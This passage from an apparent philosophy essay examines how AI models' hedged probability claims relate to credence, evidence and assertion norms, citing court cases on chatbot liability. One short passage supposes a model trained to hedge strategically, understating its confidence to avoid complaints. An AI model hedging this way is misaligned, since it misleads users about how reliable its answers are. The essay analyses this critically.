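Buchanan and Dogramaci go further and argue that a credence is a belief about evidential probability, so anyone who voices a credence also makes a claim that can be true or false. According to Titelbaum's *Precise Credences*, most theorists disagree and regard the probability as a feature of the attitude, not part of what the person believes. Titelbaum objects that children can be more or less confident of things before they have any concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that a credence requires some idea of chance, but deny that it requires thoughts about evidence. Similarly, a child can believe that it is noon without thinking about time zones, even though the time zone determines whether the belief is true.

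Another objection concerns people who can't tell what their evidence supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci describe a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that impairs their ability to interpret the data. A credence of ½ seems sensible, although the meteorologist knows that the data don't support it. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the meteorologist's total evidence includes having taken the drug, and may well support ½. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, also defends the view against cases of this kind. The same reply could apply to the treaty model. Even if the texts it learned from strongly support 1887, its record is evidence that it often gets such dates wrong, so its total evidence may support only 0.55.

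### "No, it's unlikely"

Suppose the model's answer is that the treaty is 90% likely to date from 1887, and a historian replies, "No, it's unlikely." The historian is disagreeing about the treaty, not about the model's state. The self-report reading can't explain this disagreement, because if the model and the historian are each describing their own credence, both statements could be true.

The evidence reading has the same problem if each speaker means their own evidence. The model's training data might support 1887 while the historian's archive counts against it. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that a probability claim isn't about any particular person's evidence. On their view, whoever assesses the two claims should use their own evidence, and no single body of evidence makes both true. This is a form of relativism, and it also affects when speakers must take a claim back.

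Expressivists can say that the model and the historian propose incompatible states of mind. *Epistemic Modals* (Yalcin 2007) describes a conversation as having a stock of shared assumptions. A speaker who says that it might be raining proposes that those assumptions leave open that it is raining. If we extend this to "likely", the model proposes assumptions on which 1887 is 90% likely and the historian proposes assumptions on which it is unlikely, so nobody can accept both proposals at once.

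Moss uses disagreement to argue against descriptivism in general. She imagines two demigods who believe all the same propositions but have different credences about rain. They share the same evidence and agree about which credences it supports. If this is possible, their disagreement isn't about any ordinary fact. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that this description of the case assumes what Moss needs to prove. On their view, a demigod who thinks rain is likely believes a proposition that the other doesn't.

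### "Suppose" and "if"

Yalcin's main evidence comes from what happens when people put probability words inside longer sentences. Compare:

- "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining."
- "Suppose it is raining and it probably isn't raining."

"It is raining and I don't know that it is raining" and "It is raining and it probably isn't" both sound absurd. Philosophers usually explain the absurdity of the first, a Moore-type sentence, by saying that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert. Supposing something involves no such claim to knowledge, so "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining" is easy to follow. "Suppose it is raining and it probably isn't" is still barely intelligible, so the second sentence must have some other fault. Conditionals show the same contrast. "If it is raining and I don't know it, I'll get wet" makes sense, but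 a conditional that begins "If it is raining and it probably isn't" makes no sense however it ends.

These results count against both simple descriptivist readings. It can be raining even when the speaker is confident, or the evidence suggests, that it isn't. If "probably" described the speaker's confidence or the evidence, we should be able to suppose that it is raining and probably isn't.

"It is raining" and "It probably isn't raining" can both be true, since improbable things happen. If they couldn't, then by ordinary logic it would never rain when it probably isn't raining.

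Yalcin escapes this dilemma by evaluating sentences relative to a body of information as well as a possible state of the world. He represents the information by a probability measure *P*, which assigns probabilities to propositions, and gives this rule:

"Probably *p*" is true relative to *P* if and only if *P*(*p*) > ½.

By extension, "It is 90% likely that *p*" is true relative to a probability function *P* when *P*(*p*) = 0.9. When we suppose that it is raining, we temporarily adopt information that gives rain a probability of 1. No such information can give "It isn't raining" a probability above ½, so we can't suppose that it is raining and that it probably isn't. But information can make it probable that the year was 1887 without settling the matter, so "Probably 1887" doesn't imply that the year was 1887.

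Self-reports and probability claims also differ in conditionals about hidden errors. Buchanan and Dogramaci give an example about undetectable deception, which we can adapt to the treaty. The model could reasonably say, "If someone has secretly corrupted my training data, 1887 is probably wrong." But "If someone has secretly corrupted my training data, I doubt that it was 1887" would be false, because the model wouldn't have noticed the corruption and would be as confident as before.

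Yalcin adds a problem case for the evidence reading. Suppose that nobody has any evidence about whether there is lead on Pluto, and that in fact there is none. Is it then true that there might be lead on Pluto? Yalcin finds a strong inclination to answer "no". If the sentence described what somebody's evidence leaves open, the answer should be "yes". People seem instead to judge the sentence by the information they have been asked to suppose, which rules out lead.

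Buchanan and Dogramaci's version of descriptivism is better able to explain complex sentences than the simple versions are, because it also makes truth relative to a body of evidence. They leave most of these sentences to later work, but they could use much of Yalcin's explanation.

### Voicing a credence

When Titelbaum says that the probability of his going to the office tomorrow is over 50%, an expressivist takes him to be expressing a confidence above 0.5, not reporting that he has it, just as a person who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. Swanson, in *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, calls this kind of talk "the language of subjective uncertainty". For an expressivist, the natural norm is that speakers must have the credence they express. Truth and knowledge norms don't apply directly, because the speaker hasn't stated a fact that he could get right or know.

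The comparison with "ouch" has a limit, known as the Frege–Geach problem. "If ouch, we should call a doctor" is nonsense, but a curator can say, "If it is 90% likely that the treaty dates from 1887, we should change the label", without being at all confident of that date. The probability clause must therefore mean something even when the speaker isn't using it to express a credence. Rothschild (2012) argues in *V-Expressing Credences* that any reasonable account of how we attribute graded judgements faces this problem, not just expressivism. Yalcin's rule offers a solution because the clause sets a condition on bodies of information wherever it occurs. A speaker who utters the clause alone expresses a state of mind that meets the condition.

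Expressivists disagree about whether the state of mind a sentence expresses is part of the sentence's meaning. Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld argue in *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* that it is, and report that prominent expressivists hold that it is not.

Buchanan and Dogramaci object that expressivism separates what people say from what they believe. Someone who tells us that rain is very likely hasn't told us to a high degree that it will rain, because telling doesn't come in degrees. So the probability must be part of what they told us. If we trust them, we can say that we believe what they said, which suggests that the probability is also part of what we believe. An expressivist who treats the probability as a degree of belief, rather than as part of what is believed, has to explain why people talk this way. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, Yalcin has replied in later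 work that expressing a credence is no more mysterious than expressing an ordinary belief by stating a fact.

Yalcin's expressivism allows probability statements to be held to stricter standards than sincerity. He discusses the sentence "Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease", which sounds like a research finding rather than an expression of one person's open-mindedness. On his explanation, people in such conversations try to keep their shared assumptions in line with what the relevant experts know, and they judge the claim accordingly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a treaty may well have the same aim. They could then fault "90% likely" for being out of line with what historians know, even if it perfectly expressed the model's credence.

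### Moss's probabilistic contents

Moss agrees with Buchanan and Dogramaci that people believe the very thing they assert, but she doesn't think that thing is a claim about evidence. She replaces ordinary propositions with sets of probability spaces, as Easwaran (2018) explains in a review of her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*. Each space consists of some possible worlds and a probability measure over them. "Probably 1887" corresponds to the set of spaces that give 1887 a probability above 0.5, and "It is 90% likely that it was 1887" to the set of spaces that give it 0.9. In the simplest case, a person believes one of these contents when their credences match a space in the set. The spaces are a tool for theorists, and speakers don't need to have heard of them.

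In *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, Greco describes how probabilistic contents pass from speaker to listener. If I say that it will probably rain and you accept this, our shared assumptions keep only the probability spaces that make rain probable. If you also believe me, you become fairly confident that it will rain.

This account handles the earlier tests much as Yalcin's does. The model's statement disagrees with the historian's because no probability space belongs to both of their sets. "It is raining and it probably isn't" fails even as a supposition because no space can contain only rainy worlds and still give dry weather a probability above 0.5.

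A flat statement such as "1887" also has a content of this kind, made up of the probability spaces that leave no possibility of any other year. This content is so demanding that, strictly speaking, people rarely believe or know what they flatly assert. Easwaran, for example, looked up whether Paris is the largest city in Europe and still couldn't rule out every possibility in which London is larger. Moss treats ordinary claims about belief and knowledge as loose speech, like saying that a meeting starts at 3:00 when it starts a few seconds later. For such a claim to be acceptable, the person's credences need only be close enough to the strict content for present purposes. A credence of 0.999 that the year was 1887 might be close enough for most purposes, but 0.70 seldom would be.

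### When a credence is knowledge

Moss extends Williamson's norm to these contents, so that speakers may assert that something is likely only if they know that it is likely. In Easwaran's example, a person can know that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left. That knowledge explains why it would be irrational to turn right. Similarly, in the lottery case, Elliot may know that Stanley's ticket almost certainly lost without knowing that it lost. This would explain why DeRose finds "It's all but certain that it's a loser" acceptable but not the flat assertion that it's a loser.

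Like Williamson, Moss doubts that anyone can fully define knowledge, but she keeps some familiar requirements. For a credence of 0.9 in 1887 to be knowledge, the person must have the credence, it must be true, and they must not have arrived at it by a lucky guess.

The requirement of truth is puzzling, because the treaty either dates from 1887 or doesn't. Easwaran points out that people do call probability claims true or false. For example, they say it is true that the planet will probably warm by at least 1°C over the next hundred years, and false that it will probably warm by at least 10°C. Moss explains this with a deflationary account of truth, on which "It is true that 1887 is 90% likely" has the same content as "1887 is 90% likely". Buchanan and Dogramaci consider it a weakness that this account doesn't explain what makes such a claim true.

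People who assess a credence for truth therefore have to rely on their own credences. A developer who goes by the 55% record will call "90% likely" false, while a user who trusts the model will call it true. They can also examine whether the credence meets the requirement about luck. Suppose a model had a credence of 0.90 in the answer 1887 and a record of 90% on questions like this one. If its confidence rose and fell with the quality of its information, its credence might well be knowledge. But the match with the record would be a coincidence if the model had a credence of 0.90 in every answer, and the credence would then be more like a lucky guess.

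Another question is whether statistics can provide this knowledge. Easwaran contrasts two judgements based on the same figure. In the first, someone concludes that a bird is yellow because 90% of birds making that sound are yellow. In the second, someone concludes that a person at a rodeo stole their seat because 90% of those attending did. The second judgement seems objectionable. Moss thinks that what counts as knowledge depends on which possibilities the context makes relevant, and that we are often morally required to consider that a person may be an exception to the statistics. Greco agrees that we should often consider this, but doubts that it explains enough. For example, it doesn't explain why a court may convict on eyewitness evidence, which is also fallible.

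The treaty example is more like the bird example than the rodeo one, so a developer might be able to know from the record that 1887 is 55% likely. But if a user asked a chatbot whether a named person had committed fraud, the success rate of similar accusations might not be enough for the chatbot to say that the person probably had.

### What is wrong with "90%"

Suppose that the model's credence in 1887 is 0.70 and that its evidence, including the record, supports 0.55. The four readings then give these verdicts on three figures the model might state:

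| What the statement does | "55%" | "70%" | "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the speaker's credence | False | True | False |
| Describes the evidence | True | False | False |
| Expresses a credence | Defective, as the model lacks this credence | Proper | Defective, as the model lacks this credence |
| Asserts a probabilistic content, which the speaker must know | Improper, as the model doesn't believe it | Improper, as the credence is too high | Improper for both reasons |

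If the number a model states is the best evidence of its credence, then "90%" accurately describes that credence and properly expresses it. It is still false as a claim about the evidence, and it doesn't amount to knowledge. "Probably 1887", taken to mean "more likely than not", again does better than any of the figures, and could satisfy Moss's norm if the model's confidence isn't due to luck.

The wording can also determine which reading applies. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people who say they are confident of rain attribute a state to themselves, whereas people who say "There's a high chance that it will rain" express that state. On this view, someone who measures the model's credence could correct "I am 90% sure it was 1887", while someone who knows more about the treaty could correct "There is a 90% chance that it was 1887". The contrast is less sharp in conversation, because a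 model asked only for the year can also use "I am 90% sure" as a hedge.

A self-report also requires self-knowledge that an expression may not. To know that its credence is 0.70, a model needs some access to its own state, and in a single run it can't observe what it would answer in the other 99. Buchanan and Dogramaci note a similar difficulty in people, who can usually tell that they are confident of something but not exactly how confident. They suggest that there may be no exact figure, just as Sherlock Holmes is tall but has no exact height because the stories never give one. Expressing a credence doesn't require this self-knowledge, any more than saying "ouch" requires someone to examine their pain. Training could lead a model to say "There is a 70% chance" when it is in the state that produces 70% agreement, even if it couldn't answer questions about that state. A developer could therefore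 improve a model's statements about treaties without first teaching it to describe itself.

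## What a hedged claim commits its speaker to, and when it must be taken back

A norm of assertion governs whether a speaker may make a claim. Once the speaker has made it, others can make demands of them. Suppose the treaty model answers "Probably 1887" and a museum curator plans an exhibition around that date. A historian later finds the original document, signed by the two states in 1889. The curator may want an explanation, a correction or compensation, and it isn't obvious whether "probably" weakens these demands or who has to meet them.

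### Assertion as taking on duties

Commitment accounts define assertion by the duties a speaker takes on. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held an early version. According to *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility*, he thought that a person who asserts a proposition "takes responsibility" for its truth. Robert Brandom and John MacFarlane are the best-known recent defenders. On accounts like theirs, someone who flatly asserts "1887" takes on duties

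- to defend the claim with reasons if someone challenges it,
- to let others rely on it, and to answer for it if their reliance goes wrong, and
- to withdraw it if someone refutes it.

Philosophers weight these duties differently. Followers of Peirce stress liability, so they think the curator can complain as soon as the date proves false. For followers of Brandom, who stress the exchange of reasons, the speaker need not do anything until somebody challenges the claim.

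MacFarlane objects to defining assertion by a rule about when it is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such a definition specifies an obligation but not the kind of act that creates it. A commitment account does specify the act, because it defines asserting as undertaking the duties. A liar, a lucky guesser and an expert all undertake them by saying "1887", although only the expert is well placed to do so. A philosopher can therefore accept a commitment account and add that speakers should assert only what they know or have good grounds for.

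Bart Geurts extends the idea to every kind of speech act. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, contrasts Geurts's view with intentionalism, which holds that performing a speech act means acting with an intention to affect the hearer in a certain way. For Geurts, a speaker who says that the shop is open makes a commitment to the hearer to act in line with that claim, and such commitments let people coordinate what they do. On this view, a model that dates the treaty to 1887 and later in the same conversation to 1889, without acknowledging the change, has broken a commitment.

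The theory has an advantage in explaining how children learn to talk. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, describe a puzzle for intentionalists. On the intentionalist view, even simple conversation seems to require thinking about what other people think about one's own intentions, which young children don't appear to do. Commitments may require less of this thinking, which also makes the theory attractive for machines. We can't easily establish what a language model intends or believes, but we can decide what its users are entitled to expect after it answers and check from the outside whether they get it.

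Chatbots already do much of what the duties require. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that advanced chatbots defend their statements, explain their reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves and retract claims that prove unsupported, though far from perfectly. But acting as if one had a duty doesn't mean one has it. A chatbot can apologise to the curator, but it can't pay for reprinting the catalogue. If it keeps no record of the conversation, it can't contact the curator with a correction either. A commitment account lets us assign duties without knowing what happens inside the chatbot, but someone still has to be responsible for fulfilling them.

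### How hedging changes the duties

On van Elswyk's view, speakers are responsible for signalling that they are in a certain epistemic position, not for a proposition or its truth, since a proposition isn't something a speaker does. An unhedged "1887" signals knowledge, so the curator may ask "How do you know?" After "Probably 1887" that question is out of place, but the curator may still ask why 1887 is probable. The speaker must be able to answer, and deserves blame if 1887 wasn't probable for them.

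Speakers are therefore still responsible for what they say when they hedge. If a version of the model had a credence of 0.30 in 1887 and 0.60 in 1889 but said "Probably 1887", it would be at fault even if the document was dated 1887.

The hedge also limits responsibility because, according to Van Elswyk, listeners can defer challenges to the original speaker only for a position no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. If the curator tells a colleague "Probably 1887" and the colleague asks why, the curator can refer the question to the model. But once the curator prints "1887" on a label without the hedge, the curator alone must explain how they know.

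Turri reaches a similar result by distinguishing speech acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his scale requires less credibility for a conjecture than for an assertion, and more for a guarantee. A speaker who does not want to take on the duties of assertion can conjecture instead.

A speaker who adds a disclaimer such as "Don't hold me to this" tries to limit their responsibility for a claim without weakening the signal that they know it. By van Elswyk's reasoning, the disclaimer leaves listeners with less recourse if the claim is false. It also gives them a reason for suspicion, because a speaker who wanted to deceive them would also want to avoid responsibility.

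Speakers can also hedge strategically, for their own benefit, when a plainer answer would serve the listener better. A person who knows the date may say "I think it was 1887" to avoid having to defend it in a meeting or offending someone who prefers another date. Van Elswyk's positional norm permits such understatement, but the listener loses the chance to rely on a stronger claim. This is hard to expose, because the speaker can always claim to have had doubts.

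A developer worried about complaints has an incentive to train a model to hedge in this way. Such hedging would be easier to expose in a model than in a person, because investigators could ask the model thousands of questions and check its answers. If the answers it hedged with "probably" were right 99% of the time, the word would convey much less confidence than the model's record justified. This wouldn't prove a strategic motive, since ordinary training might also produce too much caution, but the hedging would mislead users just as much in either case.

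### Who answers for the machine

The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, but never with the machine. Williams and Bayne explain his model, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The daughter speaks to the shopkeeper as her father's proxy, and he is responsible for the request. On this view, a company could make assertions through its chatbot.

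Williams and Bayne raise two objections. In the flour case we can identify the person behind the words, but a general-purpose chatbot generates its answers without direct human involvement. Probably no one at the company has ever considered when these two states signed their treaty. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel offer a better case for the proxy view. In their example, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues. But few companies endorse everything a general chatbot generates.

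The other objection comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. One reads out another person's script and is only a conduit, which poorly describes a chatbot that composes its own replies. The other is a spokesperson with more freedom, who makes assertions about what the person they represent believes and needs the same mental capacities as any other speaker. Anyone who calls a chatbot this second kind of proxy must still show that it has those capacities.

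These objections count against the claim that a company *asserts* the date through its model, but they count less against holding the company responsible for it. A carmaker can owe compensation for faulty brakes without having asserted anything, and a developer could likewise owe users a correction for a faulty answer. Nickel's third possibility, that nobody is responsible, is also realistic. If the curator had downloaded a free model and run it on a home computer, there might be no company able to correct the answer.

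If the company bears the duties, the test may be whether 1887 is probable given the company's evidence, which includes the 55% record even if the model's does not. The company could not then excuse the model's "I am 90% sure" by saying that the model had never seen the record.

### Courts on chatbot statements and warnings

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for what chatbots say, though under legal rules that differ from any norm of assertion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for advice from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested that he could claim the reduction after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this.

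Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

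According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me*, the legal test required a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, negligence, reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. The chatbot's advice was unhedged, so the tribunal didn't have to decide what a hedge would have changed. On van Elswyk's account, "You can probably claim later" would still have been improper coming from the airline. The airline's own policy ruled out later claims, so for the airline it wasn't probable that the customer could make one.

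*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) reached the opposite result. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. This happened after several failed attempts to get a summary, as Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Walters sued in Georgia, where a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts", according to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the accusation that way.

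*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, gives the court's reasons. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. He also established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The post warns that if OpenAI's disclaimers alone were enough to defeat a defamation claim, such suits would be pointless. The ruling doesn't establish that they are, because Riehl had other reasons for doubt. A reader who had seen the same warnings but knew nothing about the lawsuit might reasonably have believed the accusation.

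The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a system that it knew would make mistakes. That would have made the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and offered none. The benchmark systems that Evans and colleagues propose for identifying negligent falsehoods could supply such evidence. Walters also couldn't obtain punitive damages, partly because he had not first asked for a retraction.

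In May 2026, a regional court in Munich took a much stricter view (LG München I, 2026). It ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, from linking two publishing companies to fraud. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the legal theory as the unusual part of the case, since the court held Google directly liable. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, not making assertions of its own. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because the system had combined material from several sources into a new text.

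ASIS reports that a German court ruling on false statements in Google's AI Overviews found it insufficient to tell users to verify the information, and that Google planned to appeal. The judges observed that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every statement and link, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. This agrees with van Elswyk's distinction between disclaimers and hedges. But the order also forbids Google to say that there are *indications* of fraud by the first publisher. Weakening the allegation in this way is no defence when the indications concern other companies.

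The case also shows the difference between retracting a claim and no longer making it. After the publishers complained, the summary changed to include a warning not to confuse them with the dubious firm. Google argued that the summary had changed, so there was no risk of repetition, but the court granted most of the order anyway. Similarly, if the treaty model starts answering "1889", the curator who relied on its earlier answer has still received no correction.

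Other German judges may not follow the Munich court. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares its ruling with one from Berlin four days later, which rejected claims under trademark and competition law. The Berlin court thought users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and it declined to attribute the statements to the search company. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whose words users take the summaries to be.

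In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit over statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). The decision settled only that the case could continue. Starbuck alleges, citing the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. The judge thought it too early to rule out that the system could "review and understand its own programming". If courts come to accept a chatbot's statements about itself as evidence, a model's report that it was 90% sure might also become evidence of its internal state.

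### Was "probably 1887" wrong?

None of these rulings covers the case where someone honestly says "probably" and the less likely outcome occurs. Philosophers of language disagree about this case because they disagree about whose information determines whether 1887 is probable.

MacFarlane is a relativist, and holds that the relevant information belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, discusses epistemic modals, a class of words that includes "might" and "probably". If we apply his approach to Yalcin's rule for "probably", we get:

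"Probably *p*" is true as assessed from a context *A* if and only if P<sub>*A*</sub>(*p*) > ½,

where P<sub>*A*</sub> is the probability given the information available in *A*. Before the historian's discovery, the model could assess "Probably 1887" as true, since its probability for 1887 was 0.70. Once everyone has seen the document, the probability is close to 0. The same statement is then false, and the model must take it back. It may have done nothing improper in making it.

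Contextualists, as *Eavesdropping* explains, hold that the circumstances in which someone makes a claim determine whether it is true. On a simple version of this view, "Probably 1887" was about the evidence the model had at the time. If that evidence made 1887 probable, the statement was true and remains true. The model should now give the year as 1889, but it has nothing to retract.

According to expressivists, the model's hedged claim only expressed a state of mind. If that state changes, the model can tell the curator so. It needs to admit an error only if it was never in that state or its confidence was unreasonable.

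Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested what ordinary speakers think. In their first story, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his own death. One expert examines the planted evidence and says "Fat Tony is dead." Another says "Fat Tony might be dead." Each of 130 participants rated a single statement, such as "What Expert B said is true", from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Participants were significantly more willing to call the "might" claim true than false. A relativist of MacFarlane's kind would expect them to call both experts' claims false, because they knew that Fat Tony was alive.

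In the second experiment, with 123 participants, Fat Tony watched the experts on television and judged what they had said. The results came closer to the relativist prediction, but participants still agreed with him more when he called the "might" claim true than when he called it false.

The other two experiments were about retraction. In the first, both experts later said "I was wrong", and 82 participants rated whether each expert was right to say so. They agreed that the first expert was, and gave the cautious expert an intermediate rating. The final experiment used an example from MacFarlane in which Sally says "Joe might be in Boston" and George then learns that Joe is in Berkeley. The 159 participants saw either this version or one in which Sally says flatly that Joe is in Boston, and judged either whether her claim was false or whether it would be appropriate to take it back. The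 two judgements matched for the flat claim, but for the "might" claim, participants strongly agreed that taking it back would be appropriate and were much less inclined to call it false.

Knobe and Yalcin suggest that people may retract a claim to withdraw it from the conversation, not to admit that it was false. Sally may want everyone to stop treating Boston as a possibility. People also take back questions and orders, which are neither true nor false. On this explanation, the model should tell the curator to disregard 1887 even if its original "probably" was correct.

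The experiments all used "might", which makes a weaker claim than "probably", and participants may judge a mistaken "probably" more harshly. They also asked whether retraction was *appropriate*, whereas MacFarlane's theory makes it a duty. It can be appropriate for Sally to say "Scratch that" even if she has no duty to. When later experimenters asked about duty, English speakers generally didn't regard retraction as obligatory.

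Newer results haven't produced agreement. Marques, in *Falsity and Retraction*, also found that judgements about truth don't always match judgements about retraction, and argues against relativism. Khoo and Phillips (2017) obtained results that challenge existing versions of both contextualism and relativism, while Beddor and Egan report new data in favour of relativism. Some people may assess such claims by the speaker's information and others by their own. A model can avoid depending on either interpretation by giving the new date and stating which part of its answer it withdraws: "It was 1889, so please don't use 1887."

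### What one outcome shows about a number

A percentage makes it possible to measure how far a report was from the truth. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is

(*q* − *x*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the year was 1889, a report of 90% for 1887 costs 0.9² = 0.81 and a report of 70% costs 0.49. The last column shows the average cost over many questions on which the model is right 55% of the time.

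| Stated confidence in 1887 | Cost if the year was 1887 | Cost if the year was 1889 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

The average cost of stating *q* is

0.55 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.45 × *q*² = 0.2475 + (*q* − 0.55)².

The average score includes 0.2475 whatever single figure the model states for these questions, because that figure doesn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. The rest comes from stating a figure other than 55%, which adds 0.0225 for "70%" and 0.1225 for "90%". The score for a single answer doesn't separate the two parts, so the 0.81 for a false "90%" combines the model's overconfidence with the bad luck of being wrong on this occasion.

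A single outcome can also rank the reports misleadingly. Because the year was 1889, "55%" scores better than "90%", but "0%" would have scored better still, although nothing available to the model justified it. If the year had been 1887, "90%" would have scored best of the three in the table. A single wrong answer can conclusively refute only a report of 100%.

A wrong answer does provide some evidence about the others. It has a 45% chance if the model's true success rate is 55%, and a 10% chance if the rate is 90%, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of 4.5. Evidence accumulates quickly over several independent questions. A model with a 90% success rate would get five or fewer right out of ten in only about one of every 600 sets of ten, while a model with a 55% rate would do so about half the time. A developer who already has a record of 55 right answers out of 100 learns very little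 from the wrong answer about the treaty, which lowers the recorded success rate from 55% to 54.5%.

An inaccurate report can therefore be proper. If the model had said "55%" based on its record, it would have received a penalty of 0.30 because the year was 1889, but 55% would still have been the best figure available. If the year had been 1887, "90%" would have received a penalty of only 0.01 but would still have overstated the record by 35 points. By a belief-relative standard, the proper figure may be 70%, and the date on the document doesn't change that either. Discovering that date gives the model a reason to withdraw 1887, whatever figure it attached. The developer has a reason to correct the 90% reports even on questions the model answered correctly.

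## Whether AI systems can assert, believe or have degrees of confidence

A norm of assertion applies to the treaty model's answers only if the model makes assertions, and the belief norm requires belief, which the model may not have. Whether a system can assert and whether it can believe are separate questions. A liar asserts things without believing them, and a dog may believe that its owner is home without being able to assert it.

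### The case that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. One is that chatbots have the function of informing people. Developers fine-tune chatbots, which means training them further after they have learned to predict text, and this can give their outputs the function of being true or informative. People also keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough. Having this function fits the common view that assertions aim at truth.

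Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting people and telling stories. Users accept false sentences in a story they asked for, but complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot gives a false date. That complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presented the date as a fact. Finally, chatbots defend and withdraw their claims much as speakers do, unlike thermometers and recorded announcements.

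Models can also distinguish asserting a sentence from merely uttering it. *Assertion and Belief* gave 12 models Moore-type sentences spoken by Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". In one version, Robin asserted the whole sentence. In another, a teacher had asked her to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment. The worksheet version raised the share of "yes" answers to "Does what Robin says make sense?" by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. The increases for an ordinary sentence were 6 and 15 points, respectively.

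However, the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by considering what a speaker needs. Their answers about what Robin could say in a situation didn't match their answers about which situations she could be in, given what she said. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore more than 89% of the time. They may have learned a fact about odd sentences without treating it as a requirement on speakers.

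### Four objections

Williams and Bayne collect four objections. The first is that speakers must understand what they assert, and a system trained only on text can't understand words such as "red" or "feathery". Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp "red" through its links to other concepts, and a language model might do the same. Many models now also process images and sound, and understanding a date depends less on the senses than understanding a colour does.

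The second objection is that language models lack the attitudes that assertion requires. On many accounts, speakers need intentions and at least the capacity to believe what they say. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would assert nothing, because they intended nothing by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that outputs need certain intentions behind them even to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the model's "1887" is neither true nor false.

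Williams and Bayne answer that a system can have states that are only partly like beliefs or intentions. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true. For intentions, Williams and Bayne point to internal states that trigger a task, such as translating English into Spanish.

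The third objection is that assertion requires mind-reading. On Grice's account of meaning, a speaker intends the listener to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. The studies Williams and Bayne cite, from 2024 and earlier, found that models reasoned about other minds unreliably. But this requirement may be too strict even for people, since adults often talk to one another without such elaborate reasoning.

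The last objection is that nobody can assert anything unless the norms of assertion are in force for them, just as nobody can play chess unless its rules are in force. Some philosophers take this to mean that speakers must understand the norms or commit themselves to them. Williams and Bayne think chatbots may grasp the norms implicitly, since their behaviour largely conforms to them. But one version of the objection doesn't depend on understanding.

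### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning they serve to describe how things are, and the people it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the only function of its outputs is to be probable continuations. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still fail the second requirement.

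As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctioning a speaker in this sense involves three things:

- Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
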